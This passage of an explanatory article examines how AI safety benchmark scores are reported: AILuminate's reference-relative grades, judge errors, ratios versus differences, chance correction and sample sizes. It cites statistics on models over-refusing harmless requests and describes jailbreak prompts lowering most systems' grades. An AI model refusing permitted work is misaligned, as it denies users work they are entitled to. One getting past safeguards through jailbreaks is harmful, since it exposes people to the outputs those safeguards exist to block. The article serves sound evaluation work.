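The other reassurance is better. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the same judges also overcount the reference's violations, so the bias largely drops out when one rate is divided by the other. Some algebra shows how far this works. Let a be the true violation rate of the tested system and b that of the reference. Let r be the judge's recall and f the share of acceptable replies it wrongly flags. If r and f are the same for both systems, then

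measured ratio = [f + (r − f)a] / [f + (r − f)b].

With no false alarms, f is zero and the measured ratio is exactly a/b, because missed violations reduce both rates by the same factor. False alarms add a similar amount to both rates, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The invented examples below assume a judge that catches 90% of violations.

| | Missed violations only | Same false alarms for both | Fewer false alarms for the tested system |
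|---|---|---|---|
| True violation rate, tested system | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| True violation rate, reference | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Acceptable replies wrongly flagged, tested system | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Acceptable replies wrongly flagged, reference | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Measured rates, tested system and reference | 0.9% and 3.6% | 5.9% and 8.4% | 2.8% and 6.7% |
| True ratio | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Measured ratio | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
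| Grade | Very Good | Good | Very Good |

In the middle column, the judge has the same error rates for both systems, but the tested system still loses a grade. Violations are rarer among its replies, so only about 15% of its flagged replies are real violations, compared with 43% of the reference's. The same effect makes unsafe systems look safer. With this judge, a chatbot with a true rate of 16%, four times the reference's, would have a measured ratio of 2.2 and be graded Fair instead of Poor.

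In the more worrying right-hand column, two equally safe systems end up a full grade apart because the judge raises fewer false alarms about one of them. This could happen if, for instance, a large commercial chatbot phrases its warnings in a way the judges recognise more easily than those of a small open model. Judges might also favour systems from their own developers. Ghosh and colleagues considered Llama and Mistral models as judges, and systems from both families have published grades. Using several judges is meant to prevent this favouritism, but the final line-up is secret, so outsiders can't check how well it works.

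MLCommons could test the argument with data it already collects, since people check a small share of the judges' verdicts. If it published the judges' two error rates separately for each tested system and for the reference models, readers could see whether the rates are similar. They could also see how large f is, which determines how much of the bias remains even if the rates are similar.

The Excellent grade uses a fixed 0.1% threshold instead of a ratio to the reference model, so the judges' errors don't cancel out. A chatbot that never broke the standard would still miss the threshold if the judges wrongly flagged more than one in 1,000 of its replies. A plain refusal is presumably easy to judge, so this problem mostly affects chatbots that answer difficult prompts carefully instead of refusing.

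Another weakness of the hazard grades is that MLCommons files each violation under the category of the prompt, whatever the reply contains. If a prompt about defamation leads a chatbot to give advice on committing fraud, the violation counts against the chatbot's defamation grade.

### How the grades are spread

MLCommons' English results cover 15 systems, all from 2024. None is rated Excellent, four are Very Good, eight are Good, two are Fair and one is Poor. The Very Good systems are two Claude models, Gemma 2 9b and a Microsoft Phi model. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8b are both Good, but that band is so wide that one could have almost three times the other's violation rate.

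The Poor system, OLMo, is an older model with less safety training that MLCommons included to show how hard the test is. The two Fair systems are both from Mistral, and each was also tested with a filter that screens its output, which raised its grade to Good. A grade therefore applies to a complete system, including its filters and settings, and doesn't carry over to the same model in another product.

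MLCommons has a separate set of prompts for each language. In a trial of the Chinese version of the benchmark, it tested 15 unnamed systems and graded three Very Good, ten Good and two Fair. Three more systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, were eligible but are missing because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. If developers tend to withdraw systems they expect to do badly, the published grades are better than those of the market as a whole.

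The largest published set of grades comes from a related test. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* tested 39 unnamed systems twice, once with ordinary harmful prompts and once with jailbreaks, which are prompts rewritten to get around a chatbot's safeguards. On the ordinary prompts, three systems were graded Very Good and none Excellent. On the jailbreaks, 35 of the 39 dropped by at least one grade, six of them by two, and none was graded above Good.

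The charts show both results for each system on the same scale, with boundaries at 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which imply a reference rate of about 15%. The shared scale shows how much the attacks worsen the results. If MLCommons had instead divided each system's rate under attack by the reference's rate under attack, both rates might have risen together and many grades might have stayed the same.

The upper grades are also broad. Systems with violation rates of 0.2% and 7% would both be graded Very Good, although the second breaks the standard 35 times as often. A buyer comparing two Very Good systems learns more from their violation rates than from the shared grade.

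### When the reference improves

Ghosh and colleagues expect and want the reference to improve over time, since a better reference raises the standard for everyone. If the prompts and judges stay the same and older small models remain eligible, the reference can only stay the same or get stricter, because adding candidates can't raise the second-lowest violation rate.

A system's grade can therefore drop even if the system stays the same or improves. The invented model with 35 violations was Very Good against a reference with 72. If a new small model lowers the reference to 60, the ratio rises from 0.49 to 0.58 and the grade drops to Good. If a developer cuts a chatbot's violations from 100 to 80 while the reference falls from 72 to 48, the ratio rises from 1.39 to 1.67 and the grade drops from Good to Fair.

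Whether this is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing among today's chatbots may reasonably want a stricter scale when safer alternatives appear. But to find out whether chatbots are causing less harm than two years ago, a reader needs violation rates on the same prompts with the same judges, which the grades don't provide. MLCommons partly addresses the problem by tying each official score to a version of the benchmark. Anyone who publishes results must state the version and label scores from withdrawn versions obsolete.

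The scale would also stop working if the reference became very safe. If the reference had 24 or fewer violations in 12,000, half its rate would be 0.1% or less, so any system in the Very Good band would already count as Excellent. With a reference at four violations, a system with 12 would be Excellent by its absolute rate and Poor by its ratio. The implied reference rates of 10% to 30% are far higher than this, but the boundaries would need to be revised before the reference became that safe.

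### Comparison with the developer's previous model

Developers commonly use their previous model as the reference in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Often few other comparisons are available. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that almost all leading developers report results on shared capability benchmarks, but their reporting on responsible AI benchmarks remains sparse.

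Comparing a model with its predecessor shows existing customers whether an upgrade will make things worse. But the developer usually chooses the test, the judge and the predecessor, so outsiders have to take all three choices into account.

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) is a good example of how to report a small gain. On a test of single harmful requests, Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses 98.76% of the time (± 0.29), compared with 97.27% (± 0.43) for Opus 4, a difference of 1.49 percentage points. Assuming the two errors are independent, the 95% margin on that difference is about 0.5 points if the reported margins are 95% confidence intervals, or about 1 point if they are standard errors. Either way, the gain is larger than sampling error alone would easily explain.

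Opus 4 violated the policy on 2.73% of requests and Opus 4.1 on 1.24%. Anthropic described the results as slight improvements, but they would look much bigger on AILuminate's scale. With Opus 4 as the reference, Opus 4.1's violation rate is 0.45 times the reference rate, so Opus 4.1 would be graded Very Good.

In a 2026 comparison, however, Claude Mythos Preview did worse than Claude Opus 4.6. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that it responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, 1.4 points below Opus 4.6. Its violation rate was therefore nearly three times as high, at about 2.2% compared with 0.8%. The summary gives no margin of error for the 97.84% figure.

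The test had also changed since earlier cards. Anthropic added a category on illegal and controlled substances, separated suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merged two evaluations on child abuse. The 1.4-point drop comes from a fair comparison only if both models answered the revised set of requests. Otherwise, the new category could account for some of the drop. A margin of error doesn't cover this kind of change because it describes random variation within one test.

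In the summaries of two later cards, Anthropic compares the new model with an older one in words. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model performs "comparably" to Claude Opus 4.8 on policy violations, user wellbeing, child safety and bias. In June, Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 5 "comparable" to Sonnet 4.6 and mentioned that it had updated the part of its longer-conversation tests that deals with tracking and surveillance. A score from before the update would be a poor reference for Sonnet 5, so Anthropic would have to run Sonnet 4.6 on the updated test too.

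Calling a model "comparable" to the reference model is useful to readers only if the developer also reports both scores, their margins of error and the largest difference it would still call comparable. Near the top of the scale, a small drop in score can mean a large increase in violations. A fall from 99.8% harmless responses to 99.6%, for example, doubles the violation rate. Small losses can also add up over several releases if each new model is compared only with the last and may be slightly worse.

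The choice of predecessor can also affect how large a change appears. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests. That rate is about three quarters higher than the 0.13% for Opus 4.1, the previous model in the same product line, but more than four times the 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which belongs to another Anthropic product line. AILuminate prevents this kind of choice by using a fixed rule to pick the reference, whereas the reader of a system card has to check which earlier models the developer left out.

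## What does a baseline do to a small difference?

Anthropic could have reported Claude Opus 4.1's gain over Opus 4 as 1.49 points or as 55% fewer violations. Evaluators can express a gain in several standard ways, and near the top of a scale the resulting numbers can differ by a factor of fifty.

### One gain in six forms

In the table below, s₁ is the old model's score and s₂ is the new model's, and higher scores are better. In the first example, the share of correct answers on a four-option knowledge test rises from 40% to 43%. In the second, the share of safe responses on a safety test rises from 98.0% to 98.5%. Failures are wrong answers on the knowledge test and violations on the safety test.

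| Form | Formula | 40% to 43% correct | 98.0% to 98.5% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | s₂ − s₁ | 3 points | 0.5 points |
| Ratio of scores | s₂ / s₁ | 1.075 | 1.005 |
| Ratio of failures | (1 − s₂) / (1 − s₁) | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Relative reduction in failures | 1 − ratio of failures | 5% | 25% |
| Chance-corrected score | (s − f) / (1 − f) | 20% to 24%, with f = 25% | unchanged, with f = 0 |
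| Two-reference score | (s − f) / (h − f) | 0 to 0.5, with f = 40% and h = 46% | 0 to 0.5, with f = 98% and h = 99% |

A developer could truthfully report the safety gain as half a point or as a quarter fewer violations. The relative figure sounds larger and omits the starting level. In the introduction to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection writes that using a larger model as the "alignment teacher", one of two models from which its open-weight model Beam learned, cut over-refusals by 48.7%. That could mean a drop from refusing 40% of harmless requests to refusing 20.5%, or from 2% to about 1%, but the introduction doesn't give the rate before or after.

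The chance-corrected score is the raw score minus the floor baseline f, divided by 1 − f, the largest possible gain over the floor. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)f, and solving for k gives the chance-corrected score, (s − f)/(1 − f). Under this assumption, a model that scores 40% on a four-option test would know 20% of the answers. Real models can often rule out one or two options without knowing the answer, so k is only a rough guide to knowledge.

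Chance correction increases every difference by a third when there are four options and doubles it when there are two. The relative reduction in failures stays the same because the correction divides both models' failure rates by 1 − f. In the example, failures fall from 60% to 57% on the raw scale and from 80% to 76% on the corrected one, a 5% reduction either way.

The two-reference score replaces the guessing rate and the perfect score with two scores that the evaluator chooses. In the table, f is the old model's score and h is the score of an imaginary stronger model. With suitable references, both gains take the model halfway to the target, although one gain is six times as many points as the other.

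On one scale in *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), a model that matches a reference model called Flash scores 1.0, and a model that closes 8% of the gap between Flash and a panel of human solutions scores 1.08. Readers can easily mistake 1.08 for an 8% improvement over Flash. If Flash had a raw score of 0.60 and the panel 1.00, a model at 1.08 would have a raw score of 0.632, about 5% above Flash's.

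### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa applies the chance correction to agreement between two sets of labels, such as those of a judge and a human rater:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Here Pₒ is the observed share of items on which the labels agree. Pₑ is the share expected if each labeller kept the same overall proportions but assigned the labels at random. In the imaginary example from the opening section, 20 of the 100 items were unsafe, and the detector flagged 25 items with an overall accuracy of 85%. Pₑ is therefore 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65, so kappa is 0.57.

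Other floors give the same detector quite different scores. Its accuracy corrects to only 0.25 when the floor is the 80% that a program scores by always answering "safe". Its balanced accuracy of 81.3% corrects to 0.625, which is Youden's J, when the floor is 50%. A chance-corrected score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the floor.

Kappa's floor also depends on the answers of the system under test. A more cautious detector that flagged only five items, all correctly, would also be 85% accurate, but its chance agreement would be 0.77 and its kappa 0.35. So kappa can distinguish between two systems with equal accuracy, which a correction with one fixed floor can't do.

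In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) apply the kappa formula to F1 scores to compare results across datasets. They trained a small language model to detect distorted thinking, such as assuming the worst, in people's messages about their problems. GPT-4 had labelled the same messages under two prompts, and they trained and tested one version of the model on each set of labels. The first version had an F1 of 0.854 and the second had 0.838. After the kappa correction, the first version scored lower than the second, at 0.572 against 0.598.

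The reversal happens because the two sets of labels have different floors. Sharma and colleagues weight each class's F1 by the size of the class, and they show that random labels drawn in the true proportions a, b and c then score a² + b² + c² on average. This floor is higher when one class dominates. The published scores imply floors of about 0.66 and 0.60 for the two sets, so the first version had the higher F1 partly because its labels were easier to guess.

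Another model's corrected score of 0.331 means that it covered about a third of the distance from random to perfect. Sharma and colleagues describe this as a 33.1% improvement over the baseline, but the model's F1 of 0.548 was roughly 70% above the implied baseline of about 0.32.

### Why a fixed baseline leaves the evidence unchanged

Chance correction turns the 3-point gain on the knowledge test into 4 points. The evidence for the gain is exactly as strong as before, provided the floor is a known number and the same for both models.

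The proof takes a few lines. Any rescaling by fixed numbers has the form z = a + cs, with c greater than zero. For chance correction, c = 1/(1 − f) and a = −f/(1 − f). The rescaled difference is

z₂ − z₁ = (a + cs₂) − (a + cs₁) = c(s₂ − s₁).

Rescaling multiplies the whole difference by c, including any part due to chance, so the standard error also becomes c times as large. A significance test depends on the difference divided by its standard error, so c cancels out and the test gives the same result.

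Suppose the knowledge test has 1,000 questions and the two results are independent. The raw gain is 3 points with a standard error of 2.2, and the corrected gain is 4 points with a standard error of 2.9. Both gains are 1.36 standard errors from zero. The 95% interval is −1.3 to 7.3 points for the raw gain and −1.8 to 9.8 points for the corrected gain, so both intervals include zero.

The same argument applies to dividing by a fixed target and to two-reference scores with fixed references. These rescalings also cannot change which model ranks higher on a single test.

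The argument fails if scores below the guessing rate are clipped to zero. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, the documentation for a public leaderboard, does this, though it otherwise uses the usual formula, which converts a GPQA score of 60% to 46.67. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions scores below 25% about as often as above it. Because clipping raises the low scores to zero and leaves the high ones unchanged, the model's average corrected score is about 2.3 points instead of zero. Clipping also removes the difference between two models that score 18% and 24%, since both receive a zero.

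A cap at the top has the opposite effect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) is about models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. To check that such a model keeps its general abilities, the paper divides the model's accuracy on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, by the original model's accuracy and caps the ratio at 1. If the two models are equally able, chance will put the ratio below 1 about half the time, and the cap will lower any ratio above 1 to 1, so the average will suggest a small loss. The ratio also doesn't account for the guessing floor. If the original's accuracy was 75%, a model that had forgotten everything would still have a ratio of about a third.

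### Dividing by a measured baseline

A reference model's violation rate is an estimate from a finite number of responses. Let a be the tested model's measured rate and b the reference's, and let R = a/b. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

ln R = ln a − ln b.

When two independent quantities are subtracted, their variances (the squares of their standard errors) add. A small error in a changes ln a by about that error divided by a, so

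(SE of R / R)² ≈ (SE of a / a)² + (SE of b / b)².

The second term on the right comes from the reference, and it is zero only if b is known exactly. If the two models answer the same prompts, their results may be correlated, and the formula then needs another term, which usually makes the total smaller.

In the safety example with 2,000 requests per model, the old model has 40 violations and the new one has 30, a ratio of 0.75. Treating the old rate of 2% as exact gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 0.53 to 1.07, which is too narrow because the old rate is also an estimate. Including its uncertainty widens the interval to about 0.47 to 1.20.

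In this example, the half-point difference and the logarithm of the ratio are each about 1.2 standard errors from zero, so the evidence of a difference is about equally strong in either form.

When several models share one measured reference, an error in the reference changes all their ratios by the same factor. If models A and C have ratios of 0.4 and 0.6, C has 1.5 times A's violation rate whatever the reference's true rate is. A fresh run of the reference could still raise or lower both ratios, which matters if either is close to a grade boundary, such as those AILuminate uses.

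### When the reference has few violations

A reference model with y violations contributes a relative error of roughly 1/√y, which is 5% for 400 violations, 20% for 25, and 50% for four. Safer reference models have fewer violations, so ratios that use them as the denominator are less precise unless the test is larger.

If a reference's true violation rate is 0.2%, its expected number of violations in a test of 1,000 requests is two. It will have none in about 14% of runs, one in 27%, two in 27% and three in 18%. For a tested model with three violations, the ratio to the reference would then be undefined, 3, 1.5 or 1, depending only on chance variation in the reference's count. The difference between their violation rates would stay between 0 and 0.3 percentage points.

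A recent robotics paper contains real examples. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained AI-controlled robot arms in simulation to pick up an object without disturbing others nearby. They compared the retrained policy, meaning the model that chooses the robot's movements, with the original "base" policy. Their base-relative score combines the success rate SR with a cost C for unwanted contact:

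score = exp{−½ [(1 − SR)/(1 − SR_base) + C/C_base]}.

The base policy always scores e⁻¹, or 0.368, and a policy with no failures and no contact cost scores 1.

On the easier of two apple tasks, retraining raised the success rate only from 90.0% to 90.3%. The contact cost rose from 0.12 to 0.21 per trial, a ratio of 1.75, which pulled the score down to 0.261. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.535, so the task provides almost no information about which policy is better. On the harder apple task, the cost fell by about 4 units, from 65.89 to 61.90, but the ratio moved only from 1 to 0.94.

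The benchmark's official cost for the easier apple task also counts contact already present when a trial starts. By that measure, the same 0.09 rise is from 9.12 to 9.21, an increase of 1% instead of 75%.

On the harder onion task, the base cost was only 0.067. Cui and colleagues estimated uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from the data, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score each time. In 727 of 2,000 resamples (36%), the base cost was zero and the score was undefined. One would expect that share if all the base policy's cost came from one of the 50 starting positions, because a resample of 50 misses any given position with probability (49/50)⁵⁰ = 0.36.

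The published interval for this task, 0.494 to 0.711, can be computed only from the other 1,273 resamples. It leaves out those in which the base policy touched nothing, which are the comparisons least favourable to the new method.

With a second robot model, the base cost was zero on four of the ten tasks. Cui and colleagues put dashes in place of the relative scores for those tasks instead of adding an arbitrary constant to the denominator. This was honest, but it left one of the largest improvements in the study without a relative score. On that task, which involved a tomato, success rose from 56% to 84% while the cost went from zero to 0.06.

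For an overall score, Cui and colleagues averaged success and cost across the ten tasks before dividing. This avoids zero denominators but gives most of the weight to tasks with high costs. For the main robot model, a third of the base policy's total cost comes from a lemon task that no policy completed. They also disclose that they chose the formula after seeing results from eight of the ten tasks, and they advise reading the score alongside the success rate and the costs.

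### How rescaling can reverse an average

A fixed rescaling preserves the order of two models on one test, but it can change their order on an average of several tests, for example when one test has four options per question and another has two.

| | Four options (floor 25%) | Two options (floor 50%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, raw | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Model Y, raw | 46 | 65 | 55.5 |
| Model X, chance-corrected | 20 | 40 | 30 |
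| Model Y, chance-corrected | 28 | 30 | 29 |

Y scores 6 points higher than X on the four-option test and 5 points lower on the two-option test, so Y has the higher raw average. Correcting for chance increases Y's lead on the four-option test to 8 points and X's lead on the two-option test to 10, so X has the higher corrected average. The correction gives the two-option test more weight, because each raw point becomes 2 corrected points on that test but only 1.33 on the four-option test.

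Hugging Face adopted this method for its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024. Its announcement, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, acknowledges that normalising amounts to changing the weights of the tests. Corrected scores are arguably fairer to average, since guessing earns about half the points on a two-option test. But the correction also doubles the random error on that test. A one-point lead in either the raw or the corrected average is too small to settle whether X or Y is better, and a lead that switches between them depending on the scale deserves little trust.

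Averages of ratios can mislead even when every test has the same floor. Suppose model P violates the standard on 1% of prompts about fraud and 4% about weapons, while Q violates it on 2% of each. With P as the reference, Q's ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Q looks 25% worse than P. But P also looks 25% worse than Q if Q is the reference, because P's ratios are then 0.5 and 2.

*How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), a paper on computer benchmarks, recommends the geometric mean for normalised results. For two ratios, this is the square root of their product, which here is 1 whichever model is the reference. This removes the contradiction but no longer reflects the number of violations. With 100 prompts on each subject, P would commit five violations and Q four. The geometric mean also drops to zero if a model has no violations in one category, however many it has in the others.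 An evaluator who cares about the total should add up the violations before dividing.

Some scales take their references from the models being compared. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, assigns 1 to the best model on each task and 0 to the worst. Three models with raw scores of 70, 71 and 72 would get 0, 0.5 and 1. If a fourth model entered with a raw score of 12, the first three would get 0.97, 0.98 and 1 with the same raw scores as before.

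### A two-reference scale with moving references

Reflection used a two-reference scale to guide the development of Beam. For each evaluation, the lower reference f was the score of a model that Reflection aimed to match or beat, and the upper reference h was the score of a stronger model that served as the target. A version of Beam that matched the lower reference scored 0, and one that matched the upper reference scored 1. Reflection didn't clip scores outside that range. It averaged the scores within categories such as safety and instruction-following, then averaged the categories with equal weight.

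During development, Reflection replaced the upper references with stronger models. Suppose the references on some test were 80% and 90%, and a version of Beam scored 85%, for a rescaled score of 0.5. If a later version scored 87% but the upper reference had risen to 95%, its rescaled score would fall to 7/15, or 0.47, despite the two-point gain. Reflection therefore warns that overall scores are directly comparable only with the same set of references, and it uses the original scores to compare models on a single benchmark.

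The gap between the references also determines how much each test affects the average. Suppose two references scored 88% and 89% on a refusal test, and 40% and 80% on a coding test. With equal weights, one point on the refusal test would move the average as much as 40 points on the coding test. Gaps this small could easily occur on safety tests, since a model that is much stronger at coding may be no safer. If the stronger reference model scored below the weaker one on a test, h − f would be negative and an improvement would lower the score.

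These references are measured scores, so they have errors too. To compare two versions of Beam, Reflection resampled the tasks 10,000 times but held the references fixed, and it states that the resulting intervals leave out uncertainty in the references. Readers can still use the intervals to judge which version does better on that fixed scale, but not to judge how precisely either version's distance from the target is known.

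A suitable upper reference can be hard to find even when it is fixed. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that guessing gives a natural low score but that a high score is harder to set. The paper uses the highest and lowest scores across all its bootstrap samples as the ends of its scale, so the scale depends on the models and on chance in the resampling.

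### Which form suits which question

An operator who wants to know how many harmful replies an upgrade will prevent needs the difference in percentage points. Half a point means one fewer violation per 200 requests like those in the test. That would be 5,000 fewer per million such requests, but a service that receives 50 a year would most likely see no reduction in a given year.

Developers can use the relative reduction to see how much of the remaining problem a change removed. It is most useful near the top of the scale, where differences in points are bound to be small. Readers also need both violation counts. When the reference has only a few violations, the counts alone are more informative than their ratio.

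Chance correction is useful for measuring how far a model is above guessing, especially across tests with different numbers of options. Kappa similarly corrects a judge's agreement with human raters for chance. A two-reference score is a reasonable way to track progress towards a target during development, as long as the developer freezes the references and publishes them with the result.

To find out whether a small gain is real, a reader should check the original scores and their standard errors, because changing the scale adds no evidence.

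## When is a small gain larger than the noise?

Suppose a chatbot breaks a benchmark's safety standard on 8 of 400 harmful prompts and an updated version breaks it on 6. The violation rate has fallen by a quarter, from 2.0% to 1.5%, but a second run could easily reverse the two counts. Noise is variation in the scores that the update did not cause, and it has several sources.

| What could have turned out differently | How to measure its effect |
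|---|---|
| The choice of prompts | Calculate how much results vary from prompt to prompt, or write a fresh set |
| The responses that the model happened to give | Have the model answer every prompt several times |
| The judge's labels | Have the judge label the same responses again, then change its instructions or use another judge |
| The test software and its settings | Run the whole test again, including on other hardware and with other settings |
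| The training run | Train the model again from a different random starting point and test each copy |

A margin of error calculated from one run covers the choice of prompts and the randomness in the responses, because both affect how much results vary from prompt to prompt. It leaves out most other sources of noise, such as variation between training runs. Whether that matters depends on the claim. Someone choosing between two finished models can ignore variation between training runs, but a developer who claims that a new training method makes models safer has to account for it.

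### Eight violations against six

The statistics for comparing two scores are old, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, collects them for people who test language models. The standard error of a violation rate p on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the old version this is 0.70 percentage points, and for the new one it is 0.61. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

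√(0.70² + 0.61²) = 0.93 points.

The gain of 0.5 points is about half a standard error from zero. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 2.3.

The ratio of the two rates is 0.75. The standard error of its logarithm depends almost entirely on the two counts of violations:

√(1/6 − 1/400 + 1/8 − 1/400) = 0.54.

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 0.75 and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 2.1. The result is consistent with anything from the update removing about three quarters of violations to doubling them.

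How large would the test have to be? Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. Evaluators commonly aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist. The number of prompts needed per model is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where δ is the true difference and V is the sum of the two models' variances, p(1 − p) for each. With true rates of 2.0% and 1.5%, V is 0.0344 and δ is 0.005, so n is about 10,800. With 400 prompts, the power is about 8%. Even if the update really does cut violations by a quarter, a test of this size will miss the improvement more than nine times in ten.

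Because δ is squared, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. An evaluator can do this calculation before running anything, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends it to third-party evaluators who are choosing a benchmark. The network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

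### Giving both models the same prompts

The figure of 10,800 assumes that the two results are independent, as they would be if each version got its own random set of prompts. Developers normally give both versions the same prompts, which allows a more precise comparison. Some prompts are hard for almost any model, and a test with many of them raises both violation rates but has little effect on the difference between them. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt removes this shared variation.

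Only the prompts on which the two versions differ provide evidence of a change. If the update changed nothing, each of these prompts would be as likely to favour the old version as the new one. The exact McNemar test uses this to calculate a p-value, the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed if the versions are equally safe. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

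The table shows three ways the counts of 8 and 6 could arise. The last column applies if the true rates follow the same pattern.

| Prompts on which both versions fail | Only the old version fails | Only the new version fails | Standard error of the difference | Exact p-value | Prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 0.93 points | 0.79 | 11,000 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 points | 0.63 | 3,100 |
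| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.35 points | 0.50 | 1,600 |

Pairing can reduce the number of prompts a test needs by a factor of three to seven, but even with pairing, this gain can't be distinguished from noise. In the most favourable case, the update fixes two prompts and breaks none, which is as likely by chance as two coin tosses landing the same way (p = 0.5). An update that breaks nothing has to fix at least six prompts before the p-value falls below 0.05.

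The benefit of a paired test is easier to see with larger counts. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, retrained a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, to make it safer and checked whether it could still do mathematics. With one training method, the number of problems solved fell from 186 to 176 out of 200. Comparing only the totals gives a p-value of 0.088. The original model alone solved 16 problems, and the retrained model alone solved 6. The paired test, which uses only these 22 problems, gives a p-value of 0.052.

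Readers can use pairing only if the developer publishes results for each prompt or the correlation between the two models' results. Miller recommends reporting the correlation r as a matter of course, because it lets anyone compute the paired standard error from the two ordinary ones:

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂).

In Miller's main example, the scores of two models are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. He calculates that a benchmark needs about 969 questions to detect a three-point difference between them. Because of an arithmetic slip, he uses 1/9 as the variance of the difference. His inputs give 1/12, so about 727 questions would be enough. His advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable for differences of that size, but 1,000 questions are too few to confirm a half-point gain at a 2% violation rate, even with close pairing.

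### Related prompts

All these formulas treat the prompts as independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related prompts, such as one request in ten wordings or one question in several languages. If a model refuses the first wording, it will probably refuse the second too, so the second adds less information than a new request would.

Suppose each group contains m prompts and the results within a group have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the score is then larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

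1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If our 400 prompts are 40 requests, each worded ten ways, and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the test is only as precise as one with about 73 unrelated prompts. If ρ is 1, it is only as precise as one with 40.

Miller calculated the effect on real results from Anthropic models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The simple standard error was 0.44 points, and the clustered standard error, which accounts for questions sharing a passage, was 1.34, so the 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger than the simple one, so an evaluator has to calculate the correction for each benchmark.

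For the same reason, safety tests can look much larger than they are. RefusalBench's main set yields 705 responses per model from only 47 protein-design tasks. A careful comparison would average the difference between two models within each task and calculate the standard error from the 47 averages. Additional wordings of the same task help find failures, but they don't make a small gain much more certain.

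### Few violations, or none

Intervals of 1.96 standard errors either side of a score rely on a bell-shaped approximation, which works badly when violations are rare. With one violation in 400 prompts, the interval runs from −0.2% to 0.7%, although a rate can't be negative. With no violations, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, although 400 prompts can't prove that the true rate is zero. The approximation also overstates the evidence in the most favourable paired case above, where it gives a p-value of 0.16 instead of 0.50.

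Miller recommends this approximation for tests with many questions. But when violations are rare, even a large test can have too few violations for the approximation to work. The Wilson interval is a better choice for a single rate, and Latif and colleagues use it for results with one response per prompt. It gives a range of 1.0% to 3.9% for 8 violations in 400 responses and 0.7% to 3.2% for 6 in 400.

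A score of zero has a simple upper limit. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of seeing no violations in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the limit is approximately

p = 3/n.

A system with no violations in 400 prompts could still have a true violation rate of up to 0.75%, or one in every 133 prompts. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the threshold for AILuminate's Excellent grade, the system would need to complete 3,000 prompts without a violation. Having no violations on the 1,000 prompts for one AILuminate hazard only rules out rates above about 0.3%.

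The real limit can be higher if prompts repeat the same requests or the judge misses violations. If the 400 prompts are 40 requests, each worded ten ways, and the wordings always give the same result, the effective sample size is 40 and the limit is 7.5%. If the 400 prompts are independent but the judge misses a quarter of violations, the limit rises from 0.75% to 1.0%, because some of the responses it passed may have been unsafe.

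### Repeating the responses

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Asking each prompt K times and averaging the results reduces this part of the noise. In Miller's notation, the variance of a score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n,

where Var(x) measures how much the prompts differ in difficulty and E[σ²] measures how much the results vary when a model answers the same prompt again. If prompts are spread evenly from those a model always passes to those it always fails, asking each one twice removes a third of the variance and asking four times removes half. No number of repeats can remove more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts.

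The balance between these parts differs from test to test. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple data tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether an argument is valid, performance varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same question. Repeating each question would therefore reduce the noise more on the argument test, while adding new questions would reduce it more on the table test.

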